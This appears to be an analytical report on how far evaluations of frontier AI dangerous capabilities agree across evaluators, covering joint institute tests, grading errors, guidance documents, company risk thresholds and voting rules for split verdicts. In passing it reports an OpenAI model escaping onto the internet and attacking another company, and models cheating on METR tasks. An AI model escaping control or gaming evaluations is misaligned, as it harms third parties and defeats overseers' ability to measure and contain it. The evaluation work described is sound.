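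The simulations probably overstate the benefit, too. The published studies used different strains and sometimes different species, so they varied more than laboratories in a planned joint experiment would. Voelkl and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that biased or selectively published studies could have affected the average they treated as true. They reply that preclinical research does vary this much, and that they know of no evidence that removing the bias would bring the studies closer together.

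Real experiments have had less success than the simulations. Organizing several laboratories for every study is difficult, so researchers have tried to create similar variation within one. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, published in 2011, Richter and colleagues had six laboratories each test 64 mice. Half of the design kept conditions as constant as possible, and half varied the animals' age and what was in their cages. The variation tended to make results more reproducible, but the effect was too weak to make up for the large differences between laboratories.

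*Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* reports a similar attempt, also in six laboratories, with mice from six breeding sites and 14 measurements, including behavior and blood tests. Mixing mice from several sites did not bring the laboratories' results closer together, most likely because the breeding site had little effect on the measurements. By contrast, *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* found that spreading tests over time helped.

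Variation can help only if it includes whatever makes laboratories differ. If breeding sites account for a tenth of the variance between laboratories, mixing the sites perfectly would remove at most that tenth, and the typical difference between laboratories would fall by about 5%. The same limit applies to AI evaluators. Two evaluators who use different harnesses on the same tasks gain little if the harness barely affects the score. They may gain much more from using different tasks, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview swapped ranks when CAISI switched hacking benchmarks.

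### Shared tests and separate tests together

A shared protocol can show whether evaluators carry out a test properly. If two of them run the same tasks under the same settings and get different scores, one may have faulty software or an undisclosed difference in its setup. The Frontier Model Forum's "confirmation" works this way, and joint tests by government institutes can too. Separate designs show whether the conclusion depends on the design, which is what the Forum means by "robustness". Results from one design can't show this, no matter how many evaluators run it. Someone who saw results from only one set of Landy's materials could not have known that other materials gave the opposite answer.

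Evaluators can learn more by both sharing methods and working independently. Suppose three evaluators test the same model, each using a small set of shared tasks and a larger set of their own. The table gives hypothetical scores.

| Scores on shared tasks | Scores on own tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 52%, 55%, 53% | 50%, 54%, 56% | The result depends little on the evaluator or the tasks |
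| 52%, 55%, 53% | 30%, 54%, 75% | The evaluators test competently, but the result depends on the tasks |
| 35%, 54%, 72% | 33%, 52%, 74% | The evaluators' setups differ, and they should resolve this before comparing anything else |

The evaluators could not distinguish the second case from the third using only their own tasks, or the first from the second using only the shared tasks. The shared set doesn't have to be large, because it only has to reveal differences that would matter. If each evaluator runs 100 independent tasks and finds a success rate of about 50%, a gap of 14 points between two of them would be about twice what chance typically produces, while a gap of 3 points could easily be chance.

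Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers share the full brain maps behind their yes-or-no answers, because combining the maps showed agreement that was not visible in the answers. AI evaluators could similarly publish the result of each attempt at each task, with the number of tokens used, even if they describe private tasks only by type and difficulty. Others could then combine results from several evaluators without relying on their verdicts.

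Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also want researchers to analyze complex data in several ways, preferably with more than one team. A single AI evaluator can do part of this alone, as METR did when it calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an evaluator can only try the alternatives it thinks of. The 29 soccer teams chose 21 different combinations of factors to adjust for, and the problem with leagues and clubs emerged only when the teams talked to one another.

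### Differences between laboratories and AI evaluators

Animal researchers usually want to know the average effect of a treatment across laboratories. AI evaluators often want to know the most that a model can do, and an average over varied setups is too low for that purpose. Suppose that four equally reasonable setups, all run honestly, give scores with a standard deviation of 6 points. The best score will be about 6 points above the average of the four, and it is usually closer to the model's full ability. Separate methods are still useful here because one evaluator may find a better setup, not because their errors cancel out. Evaluators also have to repeat the best result, since the highest score is more likely than the others to include some luck.

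AI models are also easier to standardize than mice. Two evaluators can run identical copies of an open-weight model, give them the same prompts, save every step and rerun any part of the test, whereas two laboratories can never test the same mouse in the same condition. Evaluators who follow one protocol should therefore be able to match each other's results more closely than the mouse laboratories did, and a mismatch is more likely to have a cause they can find and fix. This makes shared tests an easy way to check whether evaluators carried out the evaluation correctly, but the choice of tasks is still just as important.

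Many of the effects in the psychology projects were also small. A small change can turn a weak positive effect into a weak negative one, but an AI model that breaks into a network on every run is unlikely to look harmless in another reasonable test of the same skill. Verdicts on AI models are most likely to depend on the method when a model is close to a threshold. Similarly, the brain-imaging teams disagreed most on hypotheses for which the evidence was neither clearly strong nor clearly weak.

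None of the three many-team projects could show which teams were right, and the median odds ratio of 1.31 could be wrong if most teams made the same mistake. The projects are good evidence that the choice of method affects the result, but they don't show that the average of many methods is correct.

Few AI models will ever have 29 evaluators, let alone 70. The 29 teams that analyzed the soccer data split 20 to 9 on whether the effect was statistically significant, yet three teams picked at random would all have agreed about a third of the time. Agreement among three evaluators is therefore weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, even if they worked separately.

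Evaluators also have little time. The soccer project took 20 months, while the American government asks for up to 30 days of early access to the most capable hacking models. Evaluators may have time for only two or three different designs before a release. If the model is open-weight, other researchers can try more designs after it is released, but by then nobody can withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

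## What written standards and joint tests have fixed

An evaluator with 30 days of access can't spend half of them negotiating a protocol, so evaluators have to agree beforehand on anything they want to share. A group of government bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has done much of the work of reaching these agreements. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025, then finished its first written guidance in July 2026.

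### Three institutes run the same test

In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used easy public tests because they wanted to learn how to test together and weren't looking for dangers. GSM8K is a set of school math problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as the group was then called, published these scores:

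| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes exchanged code and records of the runs, and traced the differences to how each program extracted the final answer from the model's text and how many tokens the model could use for reasoning. After debugging, Singapore's share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so the test setup had caused more than 60% of the original errors.

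The institutes found the problem because they ran the same questions in different ways. If all three had copied Singapore's original setup, they would have agreed on about 90% and missed it. A 6-point gap would not have seemed unusual if each had chosen its own questions.

The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, but it came from deliberate choices about prompting. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them for this test. The other two teams gave basic instructions and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, though Singapore added four examples. A common prompt would have brought the scores together, at about 73 or 83 depending on whose prompt the teams used. Because the prompts differed in several ways, the scores don't show whether the reasoning or the instructions gave the American team its lead.

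### One set of answers, many graders

In the second exercise, in February 2025, members shared the models' answers and divided up the grading. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore prompted two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Most of the prompts were requests for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or attempts to talk the model out of its rules. A third model graded the answers, and people at the institutes then graded those in languages they knew. The exercise tested safeguards more than dangerous abilities, but evaluators of both have to grade written answers.

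People and the grading model disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The worst were Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). Japan's institute also published a breakdown for 400 Japanese answers from each model, which shows the direction of the errors:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people judged unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the grading model | 41 | 11 |
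| Answers that only the grading model judged unacceptable | 0 | 0 |

The grading model missed about half of the unacceptable answers from one model and nearly two thirds from the other, and it never marked an acceptable answer as unacceptable. Across languages, the most common reason for disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Evaluators who all used this grader would have ranked the two models correctly but agreed on rates of harmful answers that were half the true rates or less.

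The disagreement might have been even greater if the human graders had not been able to see the grading model's verdicts. Japan's institute recommended hiding the verdicts in future, and in the third exercise the organizers kept them out of the main grading sheet.

Human graders also disagreed with each other. When the French and English graders saw similar answers to a question about disabling copyright protection, only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Still, more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in the models' answers.

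A common rubric can't settle every such case, because what counts as harm depends on where people live. The Canadian institute graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that some prompts no longer tested misuse. One of these prompts concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016.

The exercise also tested hacking. The British institute led this part and ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and on 13,000 prompts from France, with ten attempts at each. Other members then studied the records. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing on prompts and software at the start saved time and allowed a more thorough review. But because one institute ran every test, members could not compare results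 between institutes, as they had when they found the GSM8K problem three months earlier.

### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists every Network member except the United States as a participant, although the exercise used an American implementation of Cybench.

One part tested whether two agents behaved safely when a task involved fraud or sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two language models graded the results, and they disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. These rates are higher than in February, though the models and tasks had changed too. Some tasks had no agreed right answer, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. When an agent started on a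 malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people counted that as a failure, but some of the grading models counted it as a pass. Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to settle such cases before the test.

In the hacking part, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, which the report calls E and F, on Cybench and Intercode, an easier set of 79 challenges. They gave each model ten attempts per task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. After checking that their setups were consistent, they changed one setting at a time.

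| What changed | Effect on success rates |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, from Intercode to Cybench | E fell from 67.5% to 10.5%, F from 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
| Instructions to the agent | Falls of 1 to 6 points on Intercode, not statistically significant overall |
| Temperature (randomness of the output), from 0.55 to 1.15 | E's Intercode score fell by about 39%; F hardly changed |
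| Removing one programming tool | A slight decline, not statistically significant overall |

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else. Prompts had little effect here, but they had moved SQuAD2.0 scores by 9 points, so neither exercise is a basis for a general list of harmless settings.

The number of attempts could also matter. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so its score would depend heavily on whether evaluators counted a task as solved after one success in ten attempts.

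Some tasks were faulty. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the agent couldn't reach from inside the test environment, and both models failed every time. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of E's failed runs and 40% of F's. If all those runs would otherwise have succeeded, E's score would rise from 67.5% to about 72% and F's from 56.5% to about 74%, reversing their ranking. These gains are upper limits, because the keywords also caught ordinary timeouts and an agent could often get around a fault.

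The three institutes found the faults in these tasks by reading the records. They could not have found them by comparing scores, because all three used the same tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) points out that the exercise was never meant to rank models. However, an official could easily have read the scores as a ranking.

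The published accounts also contradict each other on one result. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names model F as the one that did worse at higher temperatures, while the full report names model E and gives detailed figures that support this. Readers can spot the error only because the institutes published both documents.

### Guidance on running and scoring a test

*Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. It doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results, and it leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, assessments that need an expert, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but it gives evaluators of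 dangerous capabilities no agreed method for tests on a simulated network or experiments with novices in a laboratory.

Under the guidance, evaluators should always keep grading comparable by using the same criteria, rubrics and graders. They may vary prompts and settings to suit their aim, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model can do. This resembles the distinction between comparing models and finding the most that one model can do. The SQuAD2.0 results show why the Network needed that distinction.

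The grading rule covers only comparisons between models, versions or dates, so two evaluators could each follow it with a different grader. Using different graders may be better, given how many answers the shared grader missed in Japanese. The Network also wants evaluators to check automatic grades against human grades on a representative sample, and suggests considering several graders or rubrics.

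For elicitation, the Network gives evaluators a procedure instead of fixed settings. They should divide the test into three separate parts: two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% for improving the prompts, and 20% to 30% for the final score. This prevents them from tuning a prompt to the questions that determine the final score.

Splitting a benchmark this way leaves fewer tasks for the final test. Cybench, which has 40 tasks, would have only 8 to 12. Suppose a model always solves half of the 40 tasks and never solves the rest, and two evaluators each pick 10 at random for the final test. Their scores will typically differ by about 20 percentage points, even if they do everything else identically. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. For small benchmarks, evaluators could agree on the split and keep their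 prompts separate.

The Network also advises evaluators to check that their first results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large differences. This comparison can reveal a faulty copy of the model, but not reliably with so few items. If the true success rate is 80% and a fault cuts it to 60%, the faulty copy will still solve at least four of five items about a third of the time.

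The check could also make evaluators less independent. A team that looks for bugs only when its score differs from the developer's will tend to reproduce the developer's score, including any errors. An evaluator could reduce this risk by checking its copy of the model on one public test, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and recording its results on its other tests before comparing them with the developer's.

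The guidance is most specific about how to run tests. It recommends starting with small trial runs, numbering each version of a test, keeping full records of what the model and the grader wrote, and noting the exact model and settings. The Network also recommends shared software, such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot toolkit (unrelated to the Chinese AI company). Shared software makes a test easier to repeat and avoids mistakes in homemade code, though a bug in it could affect everyone who uses it.

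Much of this builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI released for comment in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the draft's three parts: choosing aims and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The draft is voluntary and covers agents as well as plain language models, but only on benchmarks with automatic grading. Researchers at Princeton told NIST that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Model F solved 45 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, which supports their view, since an average score can't distinguish a model that always solves the same half of the tasks from one that solves every task half the time.

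The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains requirements as well as advice. According to the Network's guidance, an appendix to the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the score reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, and external validity means the result holds under real-world conditions. The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with some exceptions.

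These requirements concern the quality of a test and don't oblige two evaluators to run the same one. A test can also meet one requirement but not another. Singapore's first GSM8K score was probably reproducible, since anyone who reran the same code with the same settings should have got about 90% again, but it was not a valid measure of the model's math ability.

### Shared tasks and shared reports

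No organization has yet given evaluators a common set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Institutes share tasks case by case, as the British and American ones did for Kimi K3. Some common rules do exist for building tasks. UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires anyone who submits a test to show that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample, or one per category if the test has several categories. They must also run the test on a leading model, read the records for faults, and write automatic checks for any custom tools or graders.

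Requiring a single completed sample would not have revealed Intercode's misnamed file, because the models solved plenty of other tasks. Reading the records probably would have. A stricter rule would require a worked solution for every task, which is time-consuming if the task takes an expert 20 hours.

NIST began two projects with conflicting aims in the summer of 2026. In one, it uses hidden data and the same measures to test all the models that developers submit. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results, because the program starts with few datasets. Hidden data would help with the problem that open-weight models look better on public tests than on private ones. But the program's first tests are of models that interpret images and text, and they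 don't cover hacking or biology.

The other project is a draft framework for organizations designing their own assessments. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this framework with "one-size-fits-all tests". The two projects can coexist, since a buyer comparing products needs a common test, while a hospital checking one system needs its own. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities may need both kinds of test for the same model.

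Reporting standards have advanced further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how developers describe chemical and biological tests in the reports they publish with new models. It covers what the tests measure, how the developer ran them, and how the results affected its decisions. The authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer could follow the standard and still run a weak test, but readers would be more likely to notice.

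In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, how they elicited its abilities, what resources it had, and how they checked the results. A working group on biological tests at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, has made comparability the first of its four lines of work. NTI (2026) treats a result as a statement about one specified system under one specified procedure, and counts prompts, tools and safeguards as part of the system. By that definition, two different scores for the same model may not contradict each other, because the systems or procedures may have differed.

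In all its assessments, SecureBio follows principles that expand on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the terms of evaluators' work. Used this way, AEF-1 sets a minimum that evaluators can exceed, as a minimum token budget does.

### The argument over further standards

The Frontier Model Forum holds that a lack of technical standards makes test results hard to compare. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of such tests, even though the EU's AI Act requires testing for the models that pose the greatest risks.

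The joint exercises support the complaint, but evaluators may not need a standard test to fix the problem. The institutes resolved their GSM8K disagreement by exchanging code and records, and a reporting standard could make such exchanges routine. A standard prompt for SQuAD2.0 would have hidden how much the results depended on the prompt. A standard that prescribed the whole method would also remove the "methodological independence" that the Forum values in outside assessment.

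An organization that runs the same tests on many companies' models can produce comparable results without publishing the tasks. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests that AI companies submit their private tests to outside organizations for this purpose. It proposes that, until such organizations exist, the companies agree on shared methods for running public benchmarks, which would make their own scores much easier to compare. However, a single outside organization could make a mistake like Singapore's on every model, so it would be worth paying a second one to repeat a sample of the tests with its own code.

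Network members agree that evaluators should state their aims, explain their methods, report uncertainty and make results repeatable in principle. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they also list five questions they had not settled:

- whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what evaluators should do first when money and time are short
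- which information they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems and not only the models inside them

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members had published their own answers by July 2026. Singapore's institute dealt with whole systems and recommended realistic test environments and a mix of automatic and human grading. Canada's institute favored sharing as much as possible, except hazardous data and ways around safeguards. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the institute also asks evaluators to state what kind of user a test represents, since a typical user and a skilled attacker may get very different results from the same model.

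France's institute advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Starting with light tests is sensible for many purposes but risky when testing for dangerous capabilities. A light test with a small token budget would have missed every model that could complete The Last Ones. A light test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but evaluators shouldn't stop investigating because a model fails one.

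These are individual members' answers, and none of the three papers discusses risk models or report templates. Some participants doubted that every test needs a risk model, because a public benchmark may not measure risk at all. That is true of GSM8K, but an evaluator who reports that a model could help with an attack is assuming some kind of attacker, and readers need to know which kind. For templates, a short required core followed by free space might satisfy both sides, because readers could compare the core results and evaluators would still have room to report unexpected findings.

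Paskov and colleagues want the EU to set up a taskforce on evaluation standards, but they prefer adaptable standards and warn that fixed ones can do harm. Token limits are an example. In July 2025, the Network's two hacking models gained almost nothing beyond 1 million tokens, so a committee could reasonably have set the standard at 2.5 million. By March 2026, AISI was finding that newer models made good use of much higher limits, so evaluators held to 2.5 million would all have underrated them.

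Scores from different years can't be compared if the rules keep changing. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running both the old and new versions on a few models whenever they change a rule. They can also standardize the method for choosing a number instead of the number itself. After the 2025 exercise, participants recommended running a trial on a comparable model and setting the token limit "past the point of diminishing returns". That rule would have led to a higher limit in 2026 without being rewritten, but only if evaluators had used a recent model for the trial.

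### What evaluators share at each stage

Evaluators increasingly agree on how to run and report tests, at least in their written standards, but they still mostly use their own tasks and thresholds. They agree most on simple tests with automatic grading. Network members plan to work next on testing agents, which matters more for assessing hacking and autonomous research.

| Stage | Main documents | What evaluators are starting to share | What each still decides |
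|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Network guidance, NIST AI 800-2 | A stated aim for every test | Which attacker and route to harm, and whether to use a risk model |
| Tasks | UK AISI's standard, EU Code | Quality checks and a demand for validity | Which tasks to run |
| Elicitation | Network guidance | Separate data for tuning and for the final score | Prompts, tools and token budget |
| Execution | Network guidance, NIST AI 800-2, EU Code | Software, trial runs, full records and reproducibility | Whether to write separate code as a check |
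| Scoring | Network guidance | One rubric and grader for all models in a comparison, checked against people | Which rubric and grader, and how to count repeated attempts |
| Threshold | None of those above | No common level | Where to draw the line |
| Verdict | Outside the Network guidance | No common rule | How to weigh the results |
| Reporting | *STREAM (ChemBio)*, OpenAI's list, NIST AI 800-2 | A description of the system, method and uncertainty | What to withhold and how closely to follow a template |

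## Thresholds and rules for combining verdicts

The written standards leave each developer or government to decide how much capability is too much. Evaluators who agree about what a model can do can therefore still reach opposite verdicts because they set different thresholds. They can also reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about what the model can do, and only this kind of disagreement suggests that somebody has measured the model wrongly. A list of verdicts doesn't show which kind of disagreement occurred.

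### Disagreeing about the model or about the line

What a model can do under stated conditions is a matter of fact. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research ability, when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did, according to *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores weren't directly comparable, but the gap is still a good reason to suspect that Anthropic's setup missed much of what the model could do.

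The level of ability that counts as too dangerous also depends on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two officials agree that a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and that releasing it would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic attack each year. One thinks the benefits justify that risk and the other doesn't. Their disagreement is about how much risk to accept, so more testing of the model won't resolve it.

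Some disagreements about thresholds are partly factual. One official may believe attackers mostly lack expertise, which an AI model can supply, while another believes they mostly lack materials, which it can't. Evidence about past attackers could show which official is right, but rerunning the AI evaluation could not.

Fortune (2026) reports a July 2026 dispute over a risk threshold, which followed an incident in which an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in OpenAI's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. OpenAI had rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, "High" for hacking, the lower of the two risk levels in its safety framework. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't reach the upper level, "Critical", OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another commentator suggested that "Critical" might require a more severe flaw,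 such as one giving an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. They disagreed about what the threshold meant, so a more accurate hacking score would not have settled the dispute.

Evaluators can separate disagreements about what a test shows from disagreements about how much risk to accept by writing down in advance which results would change their verdict. Companies seldom did this in 2025. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system had solved 70% of a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and concluded that the system was not dangerous, but didn't state what score would have changed that conclusion. A reader who found 70% alarming couldn't tell whether OpenAI thought the test was too easy or was willing to accept more risk.

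### Three thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, defined partly by speed and partly by whether AI could replace researchers. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* by August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the "Critical" thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

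| | OpenAI ("Critical") | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Twice the pace without much help from AI, observed or expected | "Substantially" faster than historical rates, already achieved |
| Replacing people | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers | Could do all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities |
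| Cost of the replacement | No limit stated | Within a factor of five of competitive | Roughly comparable to people |
| What follows | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tighter security, monitoring of all AI development, published risk reports | Tighter security, plus a review before release or risky internal use |

In each column, a model crosses the threshold if it meets either the speed or the replacement condition. Google, however, treats the two conditions as separate levels and recommends stronger security for the replacement level.

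Suppose everyone agrees that, for six months, AI agents have made progress three times as fast as in 2024. This crosses Anthropic's threshold if 2024 is also the right baseline for Anthropic, but it doesn't meet OpenAI's speed condition. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace and almost seven at triple that pace. Google's verdict depends on what "substantially" means.

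The baselines may differ too. Anthropic compares progress with the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant help from AI. If that rate was 1.6 times the 2024 pace, progress at three times the 2024 pace is only 1.9 times Anthropic's baseline and falls below both companies' thresholds.

Anthropic's threshold is not lower in every case. An agent that was better than any human researcher but cost ten times as much would meet OpenAI's replacement condition and fail Anthropic's and Google's. One that cost three times as much could meet Anthropic's and fail Google's. Google's "any team" could mean at least one team or every team.

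A real measurement is even harder to match to a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its AI agents did three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). This figure measures the amount of work, while the speed conditions concern the resulting progress. Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

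In a rough model, the pace of progress is proportional to the amount of research work raised to a power a. If the agents' work is as useful as the humans', the two together do four times the work of the humans alone, so progress is 4^a times as fast. With a = 0.3, progress is 1.5 times as fast, which is below Anthropic's threshold. With a = 0.5, it is twice as fast, which is exactly at the threshold. OpenAI's fivefold condition would not be met for any a up to 1. Evaluators who agree completely on the three days could still disagree about Anthropic's threshold if they assume different values of a.

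The thresholds for biological weapons differ in similar ways. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent requires significant help with both obtaining and deploying a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model that helped only with production might meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Google asks whether the help would cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", so an evaluator has to estimate the harm as well as the model's ability.

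Companies can have good reasons for setting different thresholds. Halting development is much more expensive than tightening security, so a company can reasonably require more evidence or a greater danger before halting. But vague wording makes these reasons hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored earlier frameworks from 12 companies against practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

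Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken everyone's standards over time. For example, Google may consider the added risk of a release low if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Google's verdict on a model could therefore change after a competitor's release, even if the model had not.

### Proposals for a common line

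On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that progress past each threshold should require proof of adequate safeguards, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggest perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

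Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability p₁, the one after that p₂, and so on for N tokens, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Evaluators can calculate it without a harness, grader or special tasks, which removes several causes of disagreement. They still need to use the same text, kept out of every model's training data, and to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens.

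Perplexity doesn't measure danger. Two models could predict text equally well, yet one could be much better at hacking because of later training or better tools. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so someone would have to work out the perplexity at which people no longer can. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

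The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar objection to an OpenAI policy proposal, which mostly left policymakers to develop measurement methods, define thresholds and build the institutions that would assess models. Anthropic favors having third parties judge whether each developer has made a strong enough argument for safety, and wants countries to harmonize their standards of evidence. But it writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations should determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

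*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, proposes a more concrete red line based on METR's time horizon, with an independent body to decide when a model has crossed it. The post points out that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which it listed no outside evaluator. Independent judgment would help, but evaluators could still disagree about whether a model had crossed a limit set in hours. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so the verdict under a 40-hour limit would depend on how evaluators counted cheating.

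Even with the same threshold and scoring rule, evaluators will sometimes disagree. Suppose two evaluators have independent errors of about 10 percentage points. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, they will reach opposite verdicts half the time. If it is 10 points above, they will disagree 27% of the time, and if it is 20 points above, 4%. Using a common threshold rules out a difference in values as the cause of these disagreements.

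For that reason, evaluators lose less information by sharing a threshold than by sharing tasks. The main danger is that everyone uses the same wrong threshold. Treating the shared threshold as a minimum standard would reduce this danger, since a cautious developer or government could still act earlier and give the others some warning.

### How many alarms should count?

Once evaluators share a threshold, an official still needs a rule for split verdicts. Suppose that five evaluators each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If each raises an alarm with probability a, the chance of exactly j alarms is

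C(5, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(5−j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j evaluators from five. For a dangerous model a is 0.8, and for a safe one it is 0.1. Adding up the relevant cases gives the error rates of each rule. The last column assumes that 10% of models are dangerous to begin with.

| Alarms needed to stop a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped | Chance of danger after exactly this many alarms |
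|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 7% |
| 3 (a majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% | 74% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% | 99% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.001% | 99.97% |

If one alarm is enough to stop a model, the official releases almost no dangerous models but stops two safe models in five. With ten evaluators that share would rise to 65%, so under this rule every additional evaluator makes it harder to release a safe model. A majority rule stops fewer than one safe model in a hundred but misses about one dangerous model in 17.

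Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 8 (0.8/0.1) and each all-clear multiplies them by 2/9, so one alarm and four all-clears turn odds of 1 to 9 into about 1 to 461, or 0.2%. The right rule depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. If it is more than 461 times as bad, one alarm should be enough. If it is between about 13 and 461 times as bad, the official should require two alarms. Below 13 times, the official should require a majority, unless a false alarm is the worse mistake.

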